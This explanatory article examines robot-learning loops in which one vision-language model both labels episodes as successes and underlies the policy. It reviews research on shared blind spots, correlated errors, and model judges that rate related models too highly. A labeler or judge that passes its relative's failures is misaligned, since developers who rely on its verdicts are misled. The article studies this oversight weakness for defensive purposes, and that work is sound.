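# Shared blind spots when one vision-language model labels robot data and also underlies the robot's policy

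## How robots learn from labels that a model gives

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures or video. In robot learning, a VLM can be trained further on robot data to become a policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A VLM can also replace a person as the labeler, taking a recording of a robot's attempt and outputting whether the attempt succeeded. These labels then determine what the policy learns from. Other names for labelers include success detectors, judges and reward models.

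A policy's mistake can enter the training data as a success when the labeler makes the same mistake. Suppose the instruction is to stack the red cube on a blue block, and the table also holds an orange-red cube. The policy stacks the orange-red cube instead. The labeler receives an image of the final scene, mistakes that cube for the red one, and outputs "success". The training data now pairs the instruction with a demonstration that violates it. If both models were built from the same VLM, that shared origin may be why they made the same mistake.

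### From one attempt to the next policy

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task. During an episode, the policy receives the instruction and the current camera images, outputs a short sequence of movements, and repeats this with new images until it stops or reaches the time limit. The labeler then receives the instruction and some frames of the recording and judges whether the attempt succeeded. In filtered imitation, the policy learns to copy the episodes that the labeler accepted, and the others are discarded. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the policy is trained to increase. Some newer systems keep the failures too. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that tell the policy how good each episode or action was, so that it can learn from a bad episode without copying it. In each case,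 the retrained policy goes back onto the robot and produces the next batch of episodes.

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, ran a complete loop of this kind on five robot arms. A VLM chose a task that suited the objects on the table, the robot tried it, and the same VLM judged from the last frame whether the attempt had succeeded. After about 120 robot-hours over ten scenes, the researchers retrained the policy on its original data plus the episodes judged successful. Average success rose from 28% to 57% without any human labeling, which explains why people want such loops. The policy was a small image network guided by a separate image-generating model, so the study doesn't test what happens when the labeler and policy share a VLM.

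The labeling step can be simple. In *RADAR* (2026), which describes an automated data-collection system, a language model first turns the command into a question about the state of the table. "Move the red object from the cloth to the table" becomes "Is the red object on the cloth or the table?" A VLM answers from the final image, and a last step reduces the answer to yes or no. The question keeps the phrase "the red object", so the label depends on which object the VLM takes that to be. If the VLM picks the wrong object and correctly answers that it is on the table, the system records a success.

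These loops are getting larger. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 dual-arm robots whose pooled experience, including human interventions, continually updates a single policy. That policy reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. In *VLAW* (2026), a world model generates some of the episodes by predicting video of what the robot's actions would do. A reward model selects the generated episodes that score above a threshold, and the policy trains on them alongside real ones.

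### Why a model gives the labels

Researchers use VLMs to label robot data mainly because there is so much of it. A single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of episodes, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that watching every one is costly. A VLM is cheaper. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a labeler that takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one data-centre GPU and costs roughly $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video processing and serving.

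Some tasks don't need a VLM to label success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, notes that self-labeling has worked best where success is easy to detect, as in grasping, where a robot can tell from its own hardware whether it is holding something. Another 2026 survey with the same main title describes QT-Opt, an early system that compared pictures of a bin before and after each grasp. Neither method extends to instructions like "put the pencil sharpener furthest from the yellow pen in the bowl". For wider sets of tasks, researchers trained success detectors on human annotations, often one detector per task.

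Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, replaced those separate detectors with a general question. They fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM, on human-annotated clips paired with questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" and used its answers as labels. On a real arm handling gears, purpose-built classifiers were more accurate than Flamingo when the camera position didn't change. When the team switched to a camera behind the basket, the classifier for inserting the medium gear fell from 98.4% to 53.1% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, where chance is 50%), while Flamingo fell from 94.4% to 89.8%. Policies trained by filtered imitation with Flamingo's labels succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the gear task. The team called for a thorough study of false positives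 and false negatives before anyone used such a model as a reward.

A false acceptance is a failed episode that the labeler marks as a success, and a false rejection is a successful episode that it marks as a failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a false acceptance in which the robot fails to open a drawer, the VLM marks the attempt as a success, and a policy that learns directly from language instructions then trains on the failure as an example of "open the drawer". Under filtered imitation, a false rejection only leaves a good episode out of the training data. Even the best of the thirteen labelers that Navasardyan and colleagues tested got about one verdict in four wrong, yet systems that use such labelers typically treat their verdicts as ground truth (the real outcome).

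### One pretrained model, two kinds of output

Developers pretrain VLMs on huge amounts of web images and text. Most robotics groups couldn't afford to repeat this, so they start from a pretrained VLM, called the backbone, and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, specialised dataset. A VLM fine-tuned on robot episodes to output robot actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

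How does a model that writes text come to move an arm? RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the term VLA, wrote each action as text tokens, the units in which a language model produces its output, and trained on robot episodes and web data together. Many later VLAs instead add an action expert, an extra set of weights that reads the backbone's internal features and produces smooth motion. VLA-0 goes to the other extreme and prints its actions as ordinary numbers, with no change to the VLM at all. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, a policy is a distribution

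$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t),$$

where $A_t$ is a short sequence of future actions, $I_t$ the current camera images, $\ell_t$ the instruction and $q_t$ the robot's own state, such as its joint angles.

A labeler takes nearly the same inputs. Chen's RoboJev receives the instruction $u$ and a video $V$, from which it uses ten evenly spaced frames plus the last frame of any extra camera. It then scores two possible next tokens, "false" and "true". With scores $z_0$ and $z_1$, the probability of success is

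$$p(\text{success} \mid u, V) = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}.$$

The constants $b_0$, $b_1$ and $T$ only calibrate the result, so that a predicted 90% chance of success corresponds more closely to nine successes in ten. To make the labeler, RoboJev, Chen trained a small add-on to the language part of an existing VLM on 52,598 episode records and left the image encoder frozen. RoboJev therefore encodes images exactly as the original VLM does.

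The same pretrained vision-language model (VLM) can become a policy if it is fine-tuned to output actions, or a labeler if it is fine-tuned or simply prompted to output "true" or "false". Both must connect the words "red cube" to a patch of the image, and it is reasonable to suspect that both inherit some of that connection from the shared backbone. But Du and colleagues observe that a VLM used as a reward has to capture what the robot should do, while a policy must also capture how to do it. Fine-tuning for motion may also change the backbone, so the two models will not necessarily make the same mistakes.

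### What counts as the same error

A policy and a labeler can misread a scene in the same way, but they cannot make literally the same error, because the policy outputs actions and the labeler outputs verdicts. A model misreads a scene when its output would be right if the scene, or the meaning of the instruction, were different in some specific way. For example, if the near-red cube were the red cube, the policy's motion would be correct, and so would the labeler's "success".

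An episode contains a shared error when the policy fails because it misreads the scene, and the labeler accepts the failure as a success because it misreads the scene in the same way. The claim at issue is that a training loop stores such errors as good examples. A common backbone is a reason to expect more shared errors, but the definition doesn't require one, since two unrelated models can both mistake orange for red.

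The word "because" matters in that definition, since the labeler can accept a wrong cube for other reasons. The policy may have taken the near-red cube only because it lay closer to the gripper, or the labeler may pass any tidy stack, whatever its colour. In the log, either case looks the same as a shared colour error, with the wrong cube stacked and the episode accepted. Repainting the near-red cube green would help to separate these cases. If colour caused both mistakes, the policy should now reach for the correct cube, and the labeler should reject a recording in which the green cube ends up on the block. A policy that reaches for the nearest cube would still take the green one.

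### Why policies fail

Whether a shared error is possible depends on why the policy failed. The robot may have targeted the wrong object or place, stopped because it treated the task as finished, or had its hand slip.

There is good evidence that misreading an instruction and moving clumsily are separate problems. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested real robots on each scene with two instructions that required the same motion. One described the target by its position ("the crushed soda can closest to the airplane toy"), and the other named it directly ("the crushed Coke can"). Over 120 scenes, success for three policies rose from 60.8% to 89.2%, from 45.0% to 83.3% and from 41.7% to 81.7% when the instruction named the target. Wording can also change the path an arm takes, so the comparison does not perfectly separate the two problems. Still, the robots could clearly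 do most of the movements they were failing at.

A shared error is most likely to show up when the robot picks the wrong object. In Spa-Bench, wrong-object failures made up 74 of the 79 failures on tasks such as "the third object from the left". *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases very close to the red cube example. π0.5, a widely used VLA, grasped distractors similar in colour to the target, and on a real robot it confused a grape with an eggplant. But grasping the wrong object does not prove that the policy misidentified it. Xu and colleagues also tested policies with instructions that named a different object from the one they had trained on in that scene. Two well-known VLAs never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in any group of tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to robot data that pairs a great many images with very few instructions, so policies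 learn to act on the image and ignore the instruction. A policy might therefore grab the near-red cube out of habit, without mistaking it for red. If the labeler does mistake the cube for red, the two errors have different causes.

Stopping too soon, or never starting, is harder to diagnose. Xu and colleagues saw π0.5 stay completely still when some other object already lay in the target container, and suggest that it probably treated the task as done. In the cube example, an earlier attempt might leave a near-red cube on the blue block. If the policy then did nothing and the labeler passed the untouched scene, the two would share an error. However, a policy can also stay still for simpler reasons. In Spa-Bench, the policies correctly stayed put in 75% to 95% of trials when an object already stood in the requested position, but succeeded in only 5% to 15% of trials in matching scenes where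 the object needed moving. Tien-Smith and colleagues attribute the high score mainly to a habit of not moving when the two objects are close together.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces many bad grasps to misalignments of less than a centimetre, and lists these motor errors separately from cases where the robot performs a sound motion on the wrong object. A labeler can still accept a motor failure. For example, the robot chooses the correct red cube but sets it down badly, and the cube comes to rest against the far side of the block, where it looks stacked in the camera image. Navasardyan and colleagues mention a peg that stops just short of its hole. These false acceptances spoil the data like any other, but the policy had the right target and goal, so its error and the labeler's do not come from a shared misreading.

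A placement error can also be a shared error. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), eight robotics experts reviewed recordings of household tasks and found that failed grasps were the most common problem and that misjudged depth and location were also common. Suppose the policy misjudges depth and releases the cube in front of the block, and the labeler, given the same camera angle, labels the cube as on top of the block. Most tallies would list this under placement, but it also fits the definition of a shared error.

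How much a given loop is exposed to this problem depends heavily on its tasks. In *Failing Forward* (2026), 63.0% of 424 failed attempts at one task were failed grasps, 22.6% involved no action, and only 5.2% involved the wrong object. A loop with similar failures would give a labeler few wrong-object cases to mark as successes, although the no-action cases would need a closer look. In Spa-Bench's task of picking a cup by its state, such as the upside-down one of two white cups, the robot took the wrong cup or another wrong item of the same type in 75 of 77 failures. A labeler with the same weakness could mark many of those failures as successes.

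## Finding out what the labeler and the policy share

Before measuring how often a labeler and a policy fail together, it helps to list what they have in common. Compiling the list takes no robot time, only papers, the loop's configuration files, and model cards (developers' descriptions of the models they release). The list shows where a shared error could come from, but not how often one occurs.

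### From one set of weights to the same cameras

A labeler and a policy can have nearly everything in common or almost nothing. From most to least, the possibilities are:

1. One set of weights does both jobs, and the prompt determines whether it outputs an action or a verdict. A paper's implementation details usually settle this, since they list which model did what. In one's own loop, it is enough to check whether both jobs load the same file.
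2. The two models are copies of one checkpoint, a saved snapshot of a model during training. Typically one copy goes on learning as the policy while the other stays frozen as the labeler. The paper or the training log should give the step at which the developers saved each one.
3. The developers fine-tuned both models from one base. Many model cards have a "base model" field that names the parent. The parent may have a parent of its own, so the search has to continue back to the original pretrained model.
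4. The models have different language parts but a common vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language part. Papers name the encoder where they describe the architecture.
5. The models have only training material in common, such as pretraining data or fine-tuning labels. Robotics papers usually list their robot datasets, but the web data behind a VLM is often impossible to trace.
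6. The models receive the same camera images and have nothing else in common. The description of the robot set-up lists the views that go to each.

This order reflects how much the two models share, which may differ from how much harm the sharing does. For example, two otherwise unrelated models can both misjudge an outcome that the camera doesn't capture.

A common parent model is also weaker evidence of shared blind spots once later training has changed the inherited parts. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made two labelers from Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, by freezing the vision encoder and training the language model and the layers that connect the two. In its example of how to fine-tune the robot policy GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA instead trains the vision encoder and freezes the language model. If a labeler and a policy came from the same parent and each followed one of these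 recipes, they would no longer have identical vision encoders or identical language models. They might still have inherited the same confusion, but their common parent wouldn't be enough to establish that.

Vision encoders need the same care. *DistAL* (2026) describes a policy made from π0.5, whose backbone is a VLM called PaliGemma. A separate value function, a model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out from a given moment, scores the policy's experience. It combines a small Gemma 3 language model with a 400-million-parameter SigLIP vision encoder. PaliGemma also contains a SigLIP encoder of that size, according to *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025). The matching name and size point to a common design and probably a common origin, but the two encoders may no longer have the same weights, because PaliGemma's was trained further as part of a larger model.

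A labeler can inherit errors from models that its "base model" field doesn't list. Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues needed failures for their labelers to learn from. They had other models write instructions that a video of a successful attempt did not satisfy, and a further model check rejected bad examples. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Lee and colleagues describe this process as a teacher whose judgments the finished labeler absorbs. If the teacher can't distinguish red from orange-red, some of its mistakes may pass into a labeler with a different backbone. The inventory should therefore record which models wrote or checked the training labels, as well as which model supplied the starting weights.

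### When both roles start from one model

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a training loop in which the policy and the labeler come from the same model. The team fine-tuned PaLI-3B, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on robot demonstrations so that, given an image and a goal, it could predict either the next action or the number of steps left until the robot reached the goal. They then used one saved checkpoint from this training as the policy, which practised on the robot, and kept another frozen to evaluate the policy's attempts.

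Let $d(o,g)$ be the number of steps that the frozen model expects to remain, given the image observation $o$ and the goal $g$. The reward for an action is the drop in that number:

$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g).$$

The same prediction also gives the success label. The model declares success when

$$d(o,g) \le s,$$

where $s$ is a very small number of steps. Suppose the expected number of remaining steps falls from 12 to 10 after an action. The reward is 2. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate jumps to 25, the reward is −15. The team found this threshold much more reliable than training the model to answer a separate yes-or-no question about success.

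In the red cube example, if the frozen model mistakes the orange-red cube for the red one, its estimate falls as the robot carries the wrong cube towards the blue block, and each step in that direction earns a reward. Once the robot puts the cube down, the model labels the attempt a success and the episode ends. The label therefore determines which actions the policy learns to repeat and, on a real robot, when an attempt is over.

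The policy and the labeler are not necessarily copies of each other. The team usually saved each model's checkpoint when it performed best at its own task, so the two could come from different points in training. In one simulated task, the policy's error on held-out data was lowest after 5,000 to 10,000 training steps, but the policy needed 100,000 to 300,000 steps to act reasonably well. Depending on the experiment, the pair therefore falls somewhere between two copies of one checkpoint and two models with a common base. The team also froze the policy's vision encoder during practice, so if both models started from one checkpoint, they would have encoded images identically throughout the loop.

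The real-robot test used LanguageTable, where an arm pushes coloured blocks around a board on instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". Success rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%, whether the models had first trained on 20% or 80% of the demonstration dataset. There were only about 3% as many practice episodes as demonstrations of this type in the full dataset. Each run lasted about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots, reset a station when a block fell off or the blocks needed shuffling, and gave the models no success labels.

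So almost nothing outside the model could catch a false acceptance during training. If something other than the frozen model scored the result, the gain of 25 percentage points suggests that the labels were right often enough to be useful. The operator's duties covered only monitoring and resets, so they aren't evidence of independent scoring. Even with independent scoring, average success could rise while the robot kept pushing the wrong block in one kind of scene.

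The team then replaced the blocks with a fake banana, which neither the policy nor the labeler had encountered in its robot training. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the policy, the reward and the success detector all relied on PaLI's pretraining. That makes the result impressive, but it is also when a gap in that pretraining would be most likely to affect both the policy and the labeler. The pretraining still helped, since reward models without PaLI's joint training on images and text produced weaker policies.

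In another experiment, two simulated arms had to push a peg into a socket. An attempt succeeded only if the peg reached the end of the socket, and none of the four cameras could show whether it had. The team had to add a small bonus to the reward whenever the simulator's success condition was met. An unrelated VLM could not have detected this from the same four views either. On a real robot, this check would need something like a contact sensor, or a person looking into the socket.

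Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained VLAC (vision-language-action-critic) from InternVL, another open VLM. The abstract describes a single model that alternates between reward tokens and action tokens, depending on the prompt. For the reinforcement learning on real robots, however, the implementation details list two versions of VLAC, a policy with 2 billion parameters and a separate critic with 8 billion, so the two roles didn't share one set of weights.

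A labeler and a policy built from two sizes of one model family share more than training data but less than a common base model. The VLAC pair started from different InternVL checkpoints and then learned from a similar mixture, which included more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. The policy also learned from nearly 100 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. If both models misread something in the same way, the error could come from InternVL or from this later training. The headline results don't show what happens when a single model does both jobs.

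The 8-billion-parameter critic provides the policy's reward and determines when the task is done. To compute the reward, it compares two images and outputs how much closer the second is to the goal. Its training labels for task completion came from timing, so nobody had to mark the moment when the task succeeded. Frames from the first 80% of a successful recording were labeled unfinished, and frames from the last 5% were labeled finished.

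On four tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Zhai and colleagues then added human help. An operator could supply demonstrations for the policy to copy, move the robot and objects into positions where the policy often failed, or show it how to recover. When the operator showed it how to recover, final success averaged 98%, compared with 88% without help. Each task had only ten test attempts, so the difference is four successes out of forty.

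This kind of help gives the policy better actions to learn from, but it doesn't change the critic's verdicts. If the critic rewards the robot for moving the wrong bowl, a demonstration with the right bowl competes with that reward but doesn't correct it. Zhai and colleagues had people involved throughout, but this doesn't mean that people checked the labels.

Training one set of weights as both labeler and policy would create another problem. Every update to the policy would also change the labeler, so the standard for success could drift from one batch to the next. A frozen labeler can be wrong, but its errors stay the same, so its owner can test it once and rely on the result for longer.

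### A shared name can mislead

It can be hard to tell from product names how models are related, as NVIDIA's robot models show. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a policy for humanoid robots, with a VLM called Cosmos-Reason2-2B as its backbone. NVIDIA also promotes Cosmos Reason models for checking training data. According to one NVIDIA overview, Cosmos Reason can curate and annotate generated data, and developers can train it further into a VLA. The shared name isn't enough to establish that one model both approves the data and controls the robot, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

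The GR00T N1.5 project doesn't show Cosmos-Reason2 both checking training data and underlying the policy trained on it. In 2025, NVIDIA presented the first generation of Cosmos Reason, not the second, as a critic of synthetic robot data. That generation helped to run GR00T-Dreams, a workflow that generates training data with a video model. According to NVIDIA, its researchers used GR00T-Dreams to produce data for N1.5 in 36 hours, where collecting it by hand would have taken nearly three months. Cosmos-Reason2-2B became the policy's backbone only two versions later, in N1.7, where it replaced Eagle, the backbone of N1.6.

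The developer guide for N1.7 doesn't show it either. No Cosmos Reason model labels anything in the worked example. People wearing a virtual-reality headset record 400 demonstrations of a robot moving an apple to a plate, the policy trains on those recordings, and a simulator measures how often it succeeds.

A closer match may exist in NVIDIA's 2026 "data factory", a set of tools for producing training data. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*, an evaluator "powered by Cosmos Reason" scores and filters the generated data. If a team filtered data this way and then trained GR00T N1.7 on it, the labeler and the policy could share a checkpoint. However, the announcement doesn't specify which version of Cosmos Reason the evaluator runs. The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct as the parent of the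 2-billion-parameter model, while NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 32B* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct as the parent of the larger one. A policy built from the 2B model and an evaluator running the 32B model would therefore have different starting weights despite sharing a product name.

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that two models are independent because they have different names and come from different organisations. GR00T N1.7 and RoboReward both go back to Qwen3-VL, but a team could pair them believing that the labeler was independent of the policy. N1.7 descends from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the RoboReward models from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, so the two would be related in much the same way as the VLAC pair. That is a good reason to test for a common blind spot, though it doesn't prove there is one.

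The real-robot experiments with RoboReward don't settle that question. Lee and colleagues paired the labeler with a policy trained on BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset. That policy had no Qwen3-VL backbone, so it and the labeler have no known backbone in common. They may share some robot data, because RoboReward was trained partly on Open X-Embodiment, a collection that includes Bridge recordings, but the team drew at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the collection.

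### When a person still judges the outcome

How closely the labeling model is related to the policy matters less if that model doesn't make the final judgment of whether an attempt succeeded. For example, in RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, people label whether each attempt succeeded. They can also take over during an attempt, and the policy learns from the correction. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used RECAP to train a policy that makes espresso, assembles boxes and folds laundry.

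A value function then works out which parts of the attempt helped. It learns from a simple reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed episode}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. The value function learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left in a successful episode, and a very low value in a failed one. An action is labeled "Advantage: positive" in the training data if it improves the predicted value by more than a set amount, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on actions with either label, and the prompt specifies the positive label when the robot is deployed.

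This value function has the same general architecture as the policy, with a smaller backbone of 670 million parameters that also started from Gemma 3. It could therefore misread a scene in the same way and rate a bad action as good. But it can't change a failed episode's label to a success. If a person marks the wrong-cube episode as a failure, the penalty enters the value function's next round of training and lowers its estimate for such scenes. The PaLI loop has no comparable outside correction.

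In one laundry experiment, the team counted a T-shirt as correctly folded only if its collar was centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A labeler that ignored the collar would have counted many of the old mistakes as successes, so training on its labels would have done little to correct them.

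On the varied-laundry and espresso tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Human annotators scored the tests against written criteria. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs people to label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene.

In *VLAW*, the researchers mark each real attempt as a success or failure when they reset the robot. The model labeler, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, filters only the attempts that the world model has generated as video. The policy is π0.5, which uses PaliGemma as its backbone. Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma belong to different model families and have no known common checkpoint.

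The labeler still has a lot to do. In each of two rounds, the researchers ran 50 real attempts per type of task and generated 500 artificial ones. Average success over five types of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8% in the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives a slightly smaller gain. Training only on the successful real attempts reached 75.2%, so the generated data seems to have helped. The final tests took place on the real robot, so an artificial video wrongly labeled as successful couldn't count as a success in them.

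The two VLAW models aren't fully independent, however. The researchers used their first-round success labels both to fine-tune the labeler and to select real attempts for training the policy. If they overlooked a badly stacked block and labeled the attempt a success, both models could learn that error. PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL also learned from enormous collections of images and text, which may overlap.

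The world model is another possible source of error. The researchers replayed the robot's recorded actions inside it for 50 short clips, 20 of which had ended in failure in reality. When the world model had trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of those 20 cases. After it had also trained on the policy's own attempts, it showed success in only one. A labeler can read a video of a false success correctly and still give the wrong label, so anyone checking a loop like this has to ask where the video came from as well as which model judged it.

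| System | What the policy and labeler share | What the model's label decides | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI self-improvement (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | PaLI-3B and the same demonstrations; sometimes perhaps the same checkpoint | Reward for each action; end of a real episode | Simulator state for peg insertion; no human success labels in real-robot training |
| VLAC (Zhai and colleagues) | InternVL family and similar training data; separate 2B and 8B models | Reward for each action; whether the task is done | Human demonstrations and resets, which don't correct the labels |
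| GR00T N1.7 with Cosmos Reason (NVIDIA) | Possibly a checkpoint or a model family, depending on the version that filters the data | Which generated data to keep, if a team uses the evaluator | Simulator score in NVIDIA's example, which has no Cosmos Reason labeler |
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | Gemma 3 family; the value function has a smaller backbone | Which actions count as better than expected | Human outcome labels and human scoring of tests |
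| *VLAW* | Real episodes and their success labels; no known common backbone | Which generated episodes to keep | Researchers' labels on real episodes; tests on the real robot |

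## Why related models make the same mistakes and favour each other

A list of shared parts is only useful if models with shared parts tend to fail on the same cases. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions and their answers are public. None of those exams involves a robot, and only some of the findings apply to a labeler and a policy.

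### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right.

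On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would produce 12.7%. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with one third by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

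Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features stay the same. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared company added 6.6. An otherwise average pair that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, which is 27 points above chance. Sharing both raises the rate to about 54%, or 41 points above chance, so about two-thirds of the excess agreement would remain if the models shared neither. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

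These averages may understate the overlap between close relatives, because "same architecture" includes models that different people fine-tuned for different purposes. On Helm, a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and a Llama 3.1 model that handles only text gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which makes sense if Meta built the first on the second. A policy and a labeler that started from one checkpoint resemble this pair, at least until robot training changes them. However, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of their joint errors, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them, so no inventory would have flagged that pair.

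More accurate models also tend to share more of their mistakes. On Helm, the regression predicts about 14 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, roughly six times the effect of a shared company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same change adds about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, even though it compared each model only with models from other developers. A stronger labeler should make fewer mistakes, but a strong policy backbone may be more likely to share the ones that remain.

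Some of this agreement has little to do with how the models were built. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a hard exam and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, but recorded outcomes in robot data can also be wrong. If a policy and a labeler both conflict with the recorded outcome, someone should watch the episode again before attributing the conflict to a shared blind spot.

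### The same pattern in models that take images

Exam questions mostly test knowledge, but a labeler has to interpret images correctly. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images, correlating pairs of models' scores question by question. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean no relationship.

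| Question set | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about photos) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GQA (objects and how they relate) | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Errors are more correlated within a family, but again most of the correlation is also present between families. Suppose two models each get one VQAv2 question in five wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions. With the correlation between models from different families, that rises to about 12%, and with the correlation within a family, it rises to about 15%. Hard questions explain part of this, since any model can get a blurry photo or an ambiguous question wrong. Bugaud calculated that all 17 models together were equivalent to only about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best single model was right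 and the others outvoted it.

One possible reason VLMs from different companies fail on the same pictures is that they ignore the same visual evidence. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image relevant to each question and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. In three tests of visual perception, these probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the test. The six models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.51 between models in the same family and 0.37 between models in different families, even though the latter used different vision encoders.

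The encoders' output contained information about the blurring, but the language part made little use of it. On 83 questions where blurring had little effect on the answer, a simple classifier using only an encoder's output distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time. Yet the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of those questions. This is a reason to look beyond the vision encoder when comparing a labeler with a policy. Two models with different encoders can still share this fault, and retraining an encoder may not remove it.

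A model that ignores the image can still answer correctly by guessing what is usual. On a test of whether an object is present, one Qwen model got 10.5% of answers wrong on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive to the image, and none wrong on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On a test of basic visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive. Zhang also shows six examples that three models all answered incorrectly with more than 99% confidence. These include misread colours, which resemble the red cube problem, but Zhang picked the examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

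### What happens when one model grades another

Kim and colleagues also tested how overlapping errors affect grading. They took the most accurate model from each company or architecture and used its answers as the answer key for the other models, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong if it missed that question itself. For robot data, these errors correspond to false acceptances and false rejections of episodes. If a policy becomes more accurate than its labeler, the labeler could reject more and more of its good episodes.

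Goel and colleagues gave their judges a more realistic task. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions twice, once with the options shown and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to a judge's, correcting the similarity measure for accuracy. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

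One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had rated the weaker model higher. It also seems to have accepted many wrong answers from both.

All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could reflect quality, because better models are also more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. The association was larger for small judges, which matters here because most robot labelers with published sizes have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the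 higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

### Three ways to favour a relative

Several things could explain why the large Qwen model accepted so many of the small one's answers. Both may have had the same wrong answer, or a shared wrong belief ("belief" here means only that a model reliably gives that answer). The small model may have worded its answers much as the large one would have. Or it may have learned from text written by a related model and picked up habits that the large model scores highly. All three can happen at once, but some have more opportunity to occur in a robot loop than others.

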